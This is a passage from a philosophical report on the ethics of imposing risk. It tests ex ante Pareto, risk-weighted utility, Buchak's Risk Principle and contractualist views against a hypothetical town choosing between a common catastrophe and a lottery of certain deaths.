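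Mongin, however, thinks agreement can be spurious even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and also make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other does the reverse, and each thinks the good outweighs the bad. The organization can't share both groups' reasons in this case either.

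The town differs from cases of this kind because an official can accept both Ann's and Ben's reasons at once. Ann wants the common-fate option because it makes her safer, and Ben wants it because it makes him safer. Although they would disagree about which of them the lottery should spare, it is good that each is safer, and nothing that recommends the common-fate option to Ann counts against it for Ben. Moreover, Mongin's target is a principle about preferences. He distinguishes it from the principle that we should choose whatever gives everyone more welfare, which he thinks is open to dispute but takes very seriously. Ex ante Pareto, understood as a principle about people's prospects, is closer to the welfare principle.

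People can also agree about a probability and all be wrong in a way that an observer can detect. In Mongin's example, an urn contains only a few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, and an observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say "odd", because the other person's ball is probably black. If both say "odd", the observer can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even, though each person gave that only a 10% chance. Once the two people hear each other's answers, they will change their minds too.

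Something similar could happen with a real technology. Suppose each of several engineers has found one fault, assumes it is the only one, and supports the release. An official who has read all their reports may rightly refuse to allow it. She goes against a unanimous preference but not against ex ante Pareto, because on her better-informed probabilities the release gives everyone a worse prospect. She also isn't showing any special aversion to catastrophe, since she would have the same reason to refuse if the faults could kill only one person at a time.

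### When every theory violates the principle

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends violations of ex ante Pareto more generally, using a conflict of the kind Blessenohl found between people with different attitudes to risk. In his example, Ann maximizes expected utility and Bob is slightly risk-avoidant, with r(x) = x^1.4. A fair coin decides the outcome of a gamble.

| | Ann | Bob | Total on heads | Total on tails |
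|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 12 on heads, −8 on tails | 0 | 12 | −8 |
| Second option | 1 | 12 on heads, −8 on tails | 13 | −7 |

Ann values the gamble at 2, so she prefers it to a certain 1. Bob values it at about −0.42, so he would rather have 0. Both prefer the first option, but the second is certain to give higher total welfare. Pettigrew concludes that any plausible decision theory applied to total welfare recommends the second option. A risk-averse moral theory is therefore no worse than its rivals for violating ex ante Pareto.

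This is a fair reply to someone who rejects risk-averse theories merely because they sometimes violate the principle, but it is a poor defence of any particular violation. In Pettigrew's case we have a strong reason to override what Ann and Bob want, because it is sure to turn out worse in total. We have no such reason in the town, where the common-fate option has a 91% chance of turning out better than the lottery. Maximizing expected total welfare means overriding Ann and Bob's preference but following the residents' preference.

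### A weaker demand

Officials who distrust unanimity might still accept a condition weaker than ex ante Pareto, such as Non-Reversal, which Kurata and Nakamura consider. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, society must not rank the second at least as high as the first, but it may decline to rank them. Society can leave some prospects unranked by using several utility functions and ranking two prospects only when all the functions agree. Under mild assumptions, Non-Reversal holds exactly when at least one of those functions is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

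The town's officials could meet this condition by judging options on both the expected number of deaths and the expected square of that number. In the 9% version, the common-fate option has fewer expected deaths (90 against 100), but the lottery has the lower expected square (10,000 against 90,000), so the officials reserve judgement. Non-Reversal permits no more catastrophe aversion than this. The officials can't say that the lottery is better, or even equally good. If they hold the lottery anyway, they must tell the residents that they have raised everyone's risk of death by choosing an option they don't claim is better.

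Kurata and Nakamura's main condition, Pareto*, applies even if some residents can't compare the two options, as long as the rest prefer the common-fate option. Since no resident thinks the lottery is at least as good, the condition doesn't allow the officials to think so either.

### Choosing as if we knew who would lose

The residents agree, but none knows what will happen to her. Perhaps officials should ignore an agreement that would end if people knew more. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the best-developed argument for this in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012).

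In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet routine screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She has two medicines and must give both children the same one. The first will leave each child with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The second will leave one child with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child has an equal chance of perfect sight.

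| | State 1 (Adam, Bill) | State 2 (Adam, Bill) | Expected utility for each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine. If Teresa chooses it, she can tell each child that she did the best she could for him given what she knew, and that a guardian who knew the same and cared only about him would have chosen it too.

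Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a better-informed guardian is a better guardian. If Teresa knew that Bill would be the unlucky one and his guardian didn't, she couldn't justify the risky medicine to Bill by saying that his guardian had approved it. Teresa doesn't actually know who will be unlucky, but she knows that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that she would side with the guardian of the child who was going to lose, because she gives extra weight to the worse off. So she already knows that she would choose the equal medicine if she had all the facts. The general principle is that if we know we would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the state of the world, we should rank them that way now.

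Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa should defer to Adam and Bill, even if they are adults who want the risky medicine. The medicine is hers to give, so withholding it doesn't interfere with any choice that they have a right to make. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve concede that an agent may well have good reason to do what Adam and Bill both prefer if each has asked the agent to promote his expected interests. Public officials are partly agents of this kind, but they are also responsible for distributive justice. The Task Force therefore should not have treated a slight expected benefit to each woman as a sufficient justification.

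Someone who shares Teresa's concern for equality could still resist Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument. *How to be an Ex-Post Egalitarian and an Ex-Ante Paretian* (2017) argues that egalitarians about outcomes should give up dominance rather than ex ante Pareto, and the principle about full information is a form of dominance. But even if Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right, their argument doesn't help the town's officials.

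Suppose each resident has a guardian who knows whether the disaster would happen and whom the lottery would select. If the disaster would happen, 900 guardians want the lottery, and the other 100 don't mind, because their residents will die either way. If it wouldn't, 100 guardians want the common-fate option, and the other 900 don't mind. A fully informed official would choose the lottery in the first case and the common-fate option in the second. Since the officials don't know which case they are in, they can't use the principle to decide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated. More generally, the argument can never show that we must prefer certain deaths to a disaster that might not happen, because whenever the disaster doesn't happen, the option that risked it kills nobody.

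In the town, Teresa's concern for the worst off counts against the lottery. Suppose a third option reduces every resident's welfare to 0.89 for certain. The lottery gives each resident an expected welfare of 0.9, so they all prefer it if they maximize expected utility. An official who thinks like Teresa will override this unanimous preference to avoid a spread-out loss, since she knows that 100 people would die in the lottery so that the other 900 could be slightly better off. In the original choice between the lottery and the common-fate option, only the lottery leaves some residents much worse off than others, so an official who cares about unequal results has one more reason to agree with the residents.

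The fairness of the lottery may weaken this objection. On one view that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss, an unequal outcome is less unfair if the people who lost had an equal chance of winning. They accommodate this view by including the chance in the description of the outcome, so that a resident who dies in the lottery is described as having died despite a 90% chance of living. This could make the lottery almost as fair as the common-fate option, but probably not fairer, because the common-fate option also gives everyone equal chances and everyone has the same outcome.

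### How we pick a person out

So far we have assumed that each resident has a single prospect under each option. In *The ex ante pareto principle*, Anna Mahtani (2017) argues that a person's prospect can depend on how we refer to her.

In an example from *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020), a doctor has one dose of medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. A receptionist tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. The doctor knows that these are her two patients, but not which of them is Alice. If she gives the whole dose to the first arrival, that patient will have a welfare of 10 and the other 0. If she splits it, each will have 4. When she thinks of her patients as Alice and Belinda, giving the whole dose to the first arrival offers each an expected welfare of 5, so it is better for both than splitting. When she thinks of them as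 Ms Smith and Ms Jones, it gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, so it is worse for Ms Jones than splitting. The patients, the options and the doctor's evidence are the same under both descriptions, but ex ante Pareto favours giving the whole dose to the first arrival only when the patients are described as Alice and Belinda.

We can do the same with the town. Suppose the officials have already drawn the lottery names and sealed the list, with the 100 who would die at the top. These are the chances of survival in the 9% version.

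| How we pick out the resident | Common-fate option | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 91% | 90% |
| As one of the first 100 on the list | 91% | 0% |
| As one of the other 900 on the list | 91% | 100% |

The common-fate option is better for every resident identified by name, but it is worse for "the 101st person on the list", whoever that is. A resident's prospects under the common-fate option are the same however we identify her, because everyone lives or dies together.

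Mahtani considers two ways to repair the principle. Both use suitable sets of descriptions, meaning sets that the decision-maker knows pick out each person exactly once. The first counts an option as ex ante Pareto superior if it is better for everyone under at least one suitable set. She rejects this reading because it turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. The second, which she thinks is much more promising, requires the option to be better for everyone under every suitable set. On this reading, the common-fate option is not ex ante Pareto superior to the lottery, so officials who hold the lottery don't violate the principle.

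This is the only argument we have met that clears the officials of the charge, but it does so by making the principle very weak. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that the argument stops the principle from supporting fair lotteries. Suppose a full dose of a medicine gives a patient a utility of 1, and half a dose does almost nothing. Alice and Belinda both want to toss a coin for the one full dose rather than split it, and surely we should let them. But if we call whoever will win "Ms Lucky" and whoever will lose "Ms Unlucky", the toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than splitting the dose. Bovens thinks that merely introducing two new names shouldn't take away the moral weight of Alice and Belinda's agreement.

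The result in the town is even harder to accept. Even if the lottery kills 999 of the 1,000 residents, the last person on the list is better off under it, so on Mahtani's reading ex ante Pareto does not rule out holding the lottery to avoid a 9% chance that everyone dies. If the principle is this weak, the residents will need another way to state their complaint. They could say that, on the only evidence anyone had, the officials made every one of them less safe. The officials could hardly answer that somebody on a sealed list was better off.

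On her reading, the principle also permits the opposite mistake. Suppose officials accept an 18% chance that everyone dies in order to avoid a lottery that kills 100. Every resident, identified by name, is less safe, but the first 100 people on the list are safer, so these officials don't violate the principle either. If Mahtani is right, ex ante Pareto rules out fewer of the town's choices than it seemed to, but her argument gives no reason to prefer spreading the deaths out.

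### Losses that a count of deaths leaves out

The officials might say the residents have overlooked that if everyone in a real town died, its institutions would collapse and the projects people had worked on together would end. Mongin makes a similar point about his bridge, which will redirect trade in ways that its supporters might not have considered.

A person's prospect includes any loss that would make her life go worse. The new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 80 million people. Suppose that this disaster would also damage institutions so badly that each survivor lost 1% of the value of her life. Besides a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, each person now has a chance of nearly 1 in 1,000 of losing that 1%. In expectation, this is about as bad for her as the risk of death, so the new technology is about twice as bad for her as the older one. Everyone then has a better prospect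 if society keeps the older technology, so ex ante Pareto favours keeping it even if the officials have no aversion to bad totals.

Only losses that grow faster than the number of deaths can support this reasoning, and grief generally does not grow faster. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 80 million deaths brings roughly as many expected bereavements as 80,000 certain deaths, and fewer if whole families die together, as in Schelling's aircraft example.

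If everyone in the town dies, the collapse of its institutions can't harm any survivors, but the end of shared projects might still be a loss to the people who die. A teacher who spent forty years building up the town's school may have had a better life if the school outlasts her. Philosophers disagree about whether events after a person's death, or at the same moment, can affect how well her life went. If they can, dying along with the whole town is worse for a resident than dying alone.

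To calculate how much worse it must be, let k be the additional loss to each resident if the town ends, with the value of her own life set at 1. In the 9% version, her expected welfare is 0.91 − 0.09k under the common-fate option and 0.9 under the lottery, so the lottery is better for her if k is greater than 1/9. The next table, an original calculation, gives this threshold for two of the choices that the cautious officials make. In the last column, the loss belongs to no one in particular, and the officials weigh it against deaths.

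| What the officials choose | Extra loss to each resident if the town ends | Loss to nobody in particular, measured in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 certain deaths over a 9% chance that everyone dies | 0.11 | 111 |
| 180 certain deaths over a 10% chance that everyone dies | 0.80 | 800 |

The first choice is not hard to defend in this way, but defending the second requires each resident to lose almost as much from the end of the town as from her own death. This also leaves out the grief of the lottery's survivors. If losing 100 neighbours lowers each survivor's welfare by 5%, the threshold for the first choice rises from 0.11 to 0.61.

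A resident might also care about the town's survival without thinking that it is good for her. Mongin insists that preference and welfare can differ, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking although he would be better off if he stopped. If all the residents would accept one more percentage point of risk for the sake of the town, officials who hold the lottery are doing what everyone wants. They violate ex ante Pareto only if we ignore this wish when we describe the residents' prospects.

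Finally, suppose the end of the town is bad even though it is not a loss to any resident and the residents would not give up any of their own safety to prevent it. The value at stake is then impersonal. The total loss must still be as large as before, about 111 lives' worth, because 1,000 residents each lost about 0.11 of a life. But now the lottery really is worse for everyone, so the officials are overriding ex ante Pareto and need to say what the impersonal value is.

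The survival of humanity is the most plausible candidate. Many people think the end of knowledge, art and love would be terrible, over and above what each of us would lose by dying. (Part of the loss may be that later generations would never live, which raises difficulties of its own.) Someone who holds this view has a reason to accept some additional certain deaths to prevent extinction. She can express the view without a risk function by giving extinction extra badness, weighting it by its unadjusted probability, and maximizing expected value.

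But a disaster that kills 1% of humanity doesn't end humanity, so she has little or no such reason to accept extra deaths to avoid it. Officials who apply r(x) = x² to average welfare accept nearly two certain deaths to avoid each expected death, whatever share of the population the disaster would kill. To defend keeping the older technology when it kills 160,000 people, they would need to find an impersonal loss in the disaster as bad as another 80 million deaths. The calculation already includes the deaths themselves and any harm to the survivors, if we have described their prospects properly. An egalitarian who overrides unanimity can at least point to people who are worse off than others, but the officials can point only to the deaths happening together, and they have yet to explain why that makes the deaths worse.

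Not every moral theory can appeal to impersonal values. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualism, the view developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, counts an action as right only if it is justifiable to each person. An individual may reject a principle only for personal reasons, so the overall value of an outcome doesn't count. A contractualist official therefore can't justify a resident's higher risk of death by telling her that the town's survival matters in itself. Other officials can give her this justification, and if they are protecting the survival of humanity, she may well find it good enough.

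## Applying Buchak's test of justifiability to each person

An official who must justify a risk to each person separately needs to know which risks a person can reasonably object to. Buchak's Risk Principle is a rule for choosing on behalf of other people. If we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it. Otherwise we should choose as if he had the most risk-avoidant of the reasonable attitudes.

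### Complaints about risk and complaints about caution

Buchak defends the principle by arguing that if we follow it when taking a risk for a stranger, he can't reasonably fault us if the risk turns out badly. If we didn't know his attitude to risk, he can't reasonably complain that he would have given more weight to avoiding this outcome, because no reasonable person would have given it more. If we knew his attitude and used it, he would have given the outcome the same weight we did. The justifiability test behind the principle is therefore whether a reasonable person could reject the option as too risky for him.

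This test doesn't protect the stranger from excessive caution. If we turn down a gamble he would have loved to take, he has lost something too. Buchak replies with an example in which she drives a carpool and discovers that the seatbelts in the back don't work. She needs everyone's permission before driving anyone in that car. But she doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all the passengers would rather have ridden without them. She admits that she doesn't know why complaints about risk should count for more than complaints about caution, and that decision theory doesn't obviously suggest it. She defends the asymmetry by saying that we do seem to treat caution as the default.

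The example is persuasive partly because being late usually does little harm. If the delay would make a passenger miss the only flight to his daughter's wedding, the driver surely ought to call him first. This doesn't refute the principle, since even the most cautious reasonable person will ride without a seatbelt for a large enough benefit, but it does mean that the default can't simply be whatever is safest.

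Buchak contrasts attitudes to risk with tastes. If we are buying ice cream for a friend, a vague memory that he once chose vanilla is reason enough to buy vanilla, because no flavour is the default. We need much better evidence before we gamble on his behalf. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, thinks that she demands too much. He objects that the principle would forbid us to take a risk for an acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that he would reject it. Yet an acquaintance who turned out to be that one person in a million could hardly find fault with a decision based on such strong evidence. Buchak has some room to reply, because she leaves open whether we need to know his attitude or only have sufficient evidence of it.

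She also has to explain how cautious a reasonable person can be. She thinks maximin is too cautious because someone who follows it gives no weight to the chance of doing well. She thinks the same of choosing law school over music when the chance of success as a musician is 98% and that success would be ten times as valuable. Her tentative limit is caring about the worse half of outcomes about five times as much as the better half. She calls this limit very speculative and thinks that most people are far less cautious.

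### Thoma's objections

Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that will certainly cost him two years of life and one that has a 10% chance of shortening his life by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The expected loss is 2 years for the safe treatment and 1.8 for the risky one, so a risk-neutral patient takes the risky treatment. A patient with r(x) = x² considers the risky treatment as bad as a certain loss of 3.42 years, so he takes the safe one. Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, distinguishes three views of how a doctor should choose for him. The doctor might be free to use any rational attitude to risk, or morality might require one particular attitude, or she might have to defer to the patient. Buchak's principle requires the doctor to defer when she knows the patient's attitude and requires her to use a particular attitude when she doesn't.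 Thoma finds a gap in the case for each requirement.

Suppose the doctor knows that the patient is cautious but chooses the risky treatment anyway, and he is lucky and loses no years. If people value chances for their own sake, she may still have deprived him of something he cares about. But Buchak holds that all the value lies in the outcomes, and that an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing them. On her view the patient got everything he wanted, though not in the way he would have chosen. Thoma compares him to a shopper who always picks the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces. Someone who picks the right-hand one for this shopper does not wrong her.

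This comparison seems unfair to the patient, since how much danger he will accept matters more to him than which lettuce he buys. Thoma herself suggests that an attitude to risk might be an important part of someone's character, or something like a resolution. Even so, a cautious person may be happy for somebody bolder to act for him. It is also unclear whether we ordinarily defer in the way Buchak supposes. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that what people choose for others is relatively unrelated to what they predict those others would choose. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, go further and see little reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, except perhaps when we act as their legal proxies or elected representatives. The town's officials are presumably its representatives, so they at least have some reason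 to defer.

As for the default, Thoma points out that Buchak does not explain why complaints about risk have special status. Thoma also mentions an argument by Hecht that illustrates the opposite complaint, about too much caution. Someone whose life falls below a minimally decent standard may have only one chance of reaching it, and an overcautious guardian could take that chance away.

A possible explanation comes from Buchak's later work. When we take a risk for someone, we in effect distribute benefits among the people he might turn out to be. One of them will be badly off, and we owe him special concern, just as we do people who are actually badly off. Thoma replies that this should apply just as much when we know the person's attitude to risk. If his unlucky future self has a claim on us, it is unclear why he would lose it by being willing to take risks. The explanation may also be circular.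 Buchak used the Risk Principle to argue that society should give extra weight to the worse off, so she can't also use that conclusion to support the principle.

Buchak (2026), in a July conference talk, argues for a tight connection between taking risks for another person and distributing benefits and burdens across people. She uses this connection to develop a schema for principles that cover both known and unknown attitudes, which addresses the cases Thoma pressed her on. The circularity need not be a problem if she now supports both views from a common source instead of deriving one from the other. The schema might explain why a person's own boldness should cancel the claim of his unlucky future self, but that depends on how she fills it in.

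### The test in the town

None of these disputes affects the original choice in the town, where both options are worth r(0.9) to a resident whatever her attitude to risk. No resident can reject the common-fate option as too risky for her without also rejecting the spread-out option. The test therefore gives the officials no reason to prefer the spread-out option.

In the 9% version, Buchak's test gives a ground for preferring the common-fate option. With r(x) = x^2.5, close to Buchak's limit, a resident values the common-fate option at about 0.790 and the lottery at 0.768, so she can reasonably complain that the lottery is needlessly risky for her. Buchak considers, but doesn't endorse, a strict extension of her principle to groups, under which we may move away from the most cautious choice only if everyone involved prefers to do so. This extension doesn't support the lottery either, because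 a maximally cautious resident would choose the common-fate option.

The test concerns what each person can reject on her own behalf, so it doesn't count as an objection that the common-fate option is too risky for the town if it isn't too risky for any resident. A resident could reject that option if dying with the whole town would be sufficiently worse for her than dying alone. In the 9% version, the difference must exceed 1/9 (about 11.1%) of the value of her life if she is risk-neutral, and only slightly less, 10.5%, if r(x) = x². Her risk aversion makes this small difference because dying with the whole town, the worst outcome for her, is possible only under the common-fate option. If the two deaths are equally bad for her, her risk aversion can't change which option she prefers.

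### A small exposure in return for a benefit

The test is more demanding when the alternative is to do without the technology altogether. Suppose a release gives a person an additional exposure q to a loss L, and otherwise brings her a benefit b. Without it she gets neither, which we can count as 0. With it she gets −L with probability q and b with probability 1 − q, so her REU is

−L + r(1 − q)(b + L).

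She is willing to accept the release if this is at least 0, and rearranging gives

b ≥ L(1 − r(1 − q)) / r(1 − q).

The numerator is the loss multiplied by the weight she gives it. We divide by r(1 − q) because she enjoys the benefit only if she avoids the loss, but dividing hardly changes the result when q is small.

Let q be 1 in 100,000, as with the technology that might kill 80 million people, and let L be $10 million. For simplicity, suppose each dollar is equally valuable to her across this range. The figures in the following table are original calculations. The last column adds a 1% chance that she will die of something else in the same period.

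| Risk function | Weight on the worse half of outcomes | Weight on the worst 1% | Benefit needed | Benefit needed with a 1% chance of dying anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) = x | 50% | 1% | $100 | $100 |
| r(x) = x^2.5 | 82% | 2.5% | $250 | $250 |
| r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) | 71% | 10% | $31,700 | $550 |

Someone with the square-root function in the last row cares about the worse half of outcomes only 2.4 times as much as the better half, well within Buchak's limit. For someone with r(x) = x^2.5, the ratio is 4.7. Yet in the fourth column, the person with the square-root function needs more than a hundred times as much compensation as the other person. If everybody on Earth needed $31,700, the release would have to provide about $250 trillion in benefits, compared with $2 trillion if everybody needed $250. Buchak's limit on how we may weight the halves therefore doesn't settle whether a small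 exposure is justifiable.

Her definition of the default makes this worse. For every probability p, we should weight the worst p-portion of outcomes as heavily as any reasonable person could. If the square-root function is reasonable, officials who don't know people's attitudes must use its weight for an exposure of 1 in 100,000, however few people share it. (The default may then not be a convex function, although Buchak tentatively assumes that it is. Taking the lower of the two curved functions in the table at each probability produces a function that is not convex.)

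The last column suggests a reply for Buchak. When the person already has a 1% chance of dying, the release slightly raises an existing risk of death instead of introducing one, and even the square-root function gives such an increase a weight only a few times its probability. Buchak holds that we should evaluate whole courses of action instead of isolated choices, so she could reasonably insist on counting the other risks a person faces.

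This works only if the new loss is no worse than what the person already risks. If dying in the disaster would be twice as bad for her as dying another way, the benefit she needs with the square-root function rises from $550 to about $35,700, because the release again adds a new worst outcome. So other risks make a great difference if the technology threatens people with an ordinary death, but much less if it threatens them with something they would otherwise never face.

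### Refusing a billion pills

Some people seem to be even more cautious than the square-root function allows. In experiments run by Olivier Chanel in 1998 and 2009, subjects imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow a pill from a set of a billion identical ones, one of which was deadly. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, report that about half of the subjects in 1998 refused. If these people valued money and life on a single linear scale, they would have to value their lives at more than $220 trillion.

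Our formula gives similarly strange results. If L is $10 million, a risk-neutral person should take a pill for one cent, and a person with the square-root function should take it for about $316. Someone who turns down $220,000 must give death a weight of more than 2%, which is over 20 million times its probability.

The diminishing value of money can explain some of these refusals. Blasco and Chichilnisky find an exponential utility function that fits these refusals with a value of life between $1.7 million and $7 million. A similar function gives sensible values for small gambles, such as $149.98 for a coin-flip between $100 and $200. But some subjects would not take a pill however small the chance that it was deadly. Expected utility theory can't explain that with any utility function on which more money is always better, because the gamble must become worth taking once the chance of death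 is small enough.

Blasco and Chichilnisky explain this refusal with a rule that gives the worst outcome a fixed additional weight, however improbable it is. In the pill case, their rule is equivalent to REU with r(x) = λx for every probability below 1 and r(1) = 1, so the function jumps at certainty. With the value of life set at $3 million, as they assume, a person refuses the $220,000 however small the risk of death if λ is below about 0.93. If λ is 0.92, he gives the worse half of outcomes a weight of 54% and the better half 46%, so he cares about the worse half only 1.17 times as much. This is well within Buchak's limit. If his attitude is reasonable, officials who don't know people's attitudes can't impose even the smallest new risk of death without offering each person a large benefit.

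I doubt that this attitude is reasonable. Most people who refuse the pill will drive across town to save a few dollars, at a much greater risk of death. Perhaps they can't picture one pill in a billion, or find the offer repugnant. Their answers are also hypothetical, and a person can have good reasons for refusing a stranger's pill that are unrelated to how he weights probabilities. If Buchak wants to exclude this attitude, she needs to limit the weight of very improbable outcomes as well as the weight of the worse half.

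### Giving the cautious extra weight

People's attitudes to risk differ widely, so officials also need a way to combine those attitudes. Pettigrew imagines eight mountaineers roped together. Their leader reaches a dangerous section where a fall would badly injure them all, and she can't consult the others before deciding whether to go on. She knows that they agree about the probabilities and the value of each outcome, but three are cautious enough to want to descend and five want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them down.

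He doesn't think the most cautious person should always get his way. In an earlier essay, *What we together risk*, he considers a community of five million people deciding whether to replace its coal-fired power stations with nuclear ones. Everyone agrees about how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Four and a half million people want the nuclear stations, and the other half a million are too cautious to want them. Surely the community may build them. The cautious also don't have priority when nobody could be harmed. Suppose one partner in a couple has to decide for both whether to stay in Bristol or take a chance on Paris, and they are sure to enjoy life in either city. He may choose Paris even though the other is more cautious.

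Pettigrew therefore proposes that when a choice might harm people, we should use a group risk function that combines theirs, with more weight on the cautious. One way to do this is to take a weighted average,

r_G = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₙrₙ,

where the weights sum to 1 and a more risk-avoidant person gets a larger weight.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that there is no principled reason to give cautious attitudes more weight. We could give every reasonable attitude equal weight, or rank one option above another only when all reasonable attitudes agree. They don't claim that there is a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to people who haven't consented, but they think such a duty would explain more naturally why many of us want the leader to descend. It would also explain why it seems permissible for a doctor to perform a risky operation on a consenting patient, even if she doesn't know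 his attitude to risk. Pettigrew had considered a similar explanation and rejected it because half a million people don't consent to the nuclear stations. Someone who believes in the duty might answer that the risk to each of them isn't significant, but she would then have to explain how large a risk must be to count as significant.

Averaging risk functions has another drawback when probabilities are very small. Suppose 99% of people are risk-neutral and 1% have λ = 0.92 and refuse the pill at any odds. Even if the average gives cautious people no more weight than others, the group function adds 0.08% to the weight of the worst outcome. For a disaster that would strike everyone or no one, each person then needs a benefit worth about $8,000 to justify the risk, however unlikely the disaster is. The 1% would therefore come close to having the veto that Pettigrew wanted to deny them.

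### Justifying the act or justifying the risk function

Officials can apply each person's own risk function to her prospect, as an ex ante rule does, or they can follow Pettigrew and apply a group risk function to total welfare. Mogensen argues that Pettigrew's approach is incompatible with the reasons for deferring to people. In his case of Afryea and Beom-seok, both people prefer the same gamble, while total welfare is certain to be the same under either gamble. If we owe each of them a justification, we should choose the gamble they both prefer. Choosing the other would resemble paternalism, because we would replace each person's judgement about how to promote her own welfare with ours. Mogensen thinks this may be harder to justify than ordinary paternalism if we concede that her judgement is as reasonable as our own.

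Pettigrew's reply, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), denies that the act itself is the main thing we must justify. A utilitarian already knows that total welfare is what is valuable, but utilitarianism leaves open how to pursue it under uncertainty. Suppose Asa thinks there is a 50% chance that the stock market will rise, and Bea, who has the same evidence, thinks the chance is 25%. If both are reasonable, a utilitarian who chooses for them still has to settle on a probability, and she might look for one that she can justify to each of them. She can look for a risk function in the same way, without thinking that anything besides welfare has value.

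It follows that the utilitarian may have to override both Asa and Bea. They are cautious, and each would rather have 2 for certain than an even chance of 5 or nothing. But if one of them will get 5 whenever the other gets nothing, the gamble gives a total of 5 for certain, compared with 4 if both take the safe option. The utilitarian therefore chooses the gamble, and explains to Asa and Bea that she was considering their total welfare while each of them was considering only their own.

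Mogensen is not convinced. If the pursuit of good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it doesn't favour one reasonable risk function over another, then we have no moral reason to prefer one. A duty to use a function that people can accept must come from respect for them. But it is hard to see how we respect Afryea and Beom-seok by adopting their risk function if we then ignore what they both want. Total welfare is the same under both gambles, so any risk function would have permitted the choice they disliked.

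The town is a harder case for Pettigrew because the group function determines the choice there. For the version in which the common-fate option carries a 10% risk, the next table shows the largest number of lottery deaths that officials will accept if they apply Pettigrew's weighted average to the town's total welfare. The calculation is original to this report.

| Residents' attitudes | Value of the common-fate option | Most deaths accepted in the lottery |
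|---|---|---|
| All risk-neutral | 0.900 | 100 |
| Half risk-neutral, half with r(x) = x^2.5, equal weights | 0.834 | 165 |
| The same, with double weight for the cautious | 0.812 | 187 |
| All with r(x) = x^2.5 | 0.768 | 231 |

The more cautious the residents are about their own lives, the greater the risk of death the officials will impose on them. If everyone has r(x) = x^2.5, the officials will replace each resident's 10% chance of dying with a lottery that gives her a 23.1% chance. Giving extra weight to the cautious, which was supposed to protect them, raises everyone's risk further.

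In the case of Asa and Bea, the utilitarian could at least promise a higher total whatever happened. The town's officials can tell a resident only that they used a risk function she accepts. But she accepts it as a way of protecting herself, and they have used it to make her less safe. Pettigrew could accept this result, as he accepts that permissive rationality sometimes requires us to override unanimous preferences. But I very much doubt that the officials have justified anything to her. Mogensen is right that if we owe people respect for their attitudes to risk, we owe it to them when we evaluate their own prospects.

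### Discounting complaints by their probability

Contractualists also ask whether we can justify a choice to each person, but they need not use a risk function. Ex ante contractualists, among whom Thoma counts Johann Frick and Aaron James, ask whether people can accept, before anyone knows what will happen, the risks we impose on them. On the simplest version of this view, we measure a person's complaint by multiplying the harm she might suffer by its probability. In the 9% version of the town's choice, each resident's complaint is 0.09 of a death against the common-fate option and 0.1 against the lottery, so the officials should choose the common-fate option.

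On the ex post view, we discount the complaints people would have in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome. If the disaster strikes, all 1,000 residents will have a complaint against the common-fate option, but each complaint is discounted to 0.09 of a death. The lottery is certain to leave 100 people with a complaint, so we don't discount theirs. A contractualist who compares complaints one at a time, without adding them up, will regard each complaint against the lottery as more than ten times as strong, and so will choose the common-fate option. She will choose it for the same reason even in the original pair, where the expected deaths are equal.

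We get the same result for the technology that might kill 80 million people. On the ex ante view, it is equivalent to the older technology, because each person's risk is 1 in 100,000 under both. On the ex post view, each of the 80 million possible victims has a complaint worth 1/1,000 of a death, whereas it is practically certain that about 80,000 people will have a complaint of almost full strength against the older technology. Discounting complaints therefore either leaves the officials indifferent or gives them a reason to accept the catastrophic risk.

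These views can also give large risks very little weight. Suppose one known patient will die if we withhold the new technology. Her complaint is a certain death, but each other person's complaint against the release is worth only 1/100,000 of a death. If we can't add complaints together, hers is by far the strongest, so we should release a technology with 80,000 expected deaths to save one person. Using Buchak's weights instead of plain probabilities would not change this, because even with the square-root function, each of the other complaints is worth only about 0.3% of a death.

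In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran argues that scepticism about adding up claims conflicts with giving priority to people in the very far future. According to a forum *Summary* of an earlier version of her paper, efforts to reduce catastrophic risk generate only weak complaints from future individuals on both the ex ante and the ex post view. The complaints are weak because of uncertainty, not because she counts future lives for less, so a similar argument applies to present people whose individual risks are small.

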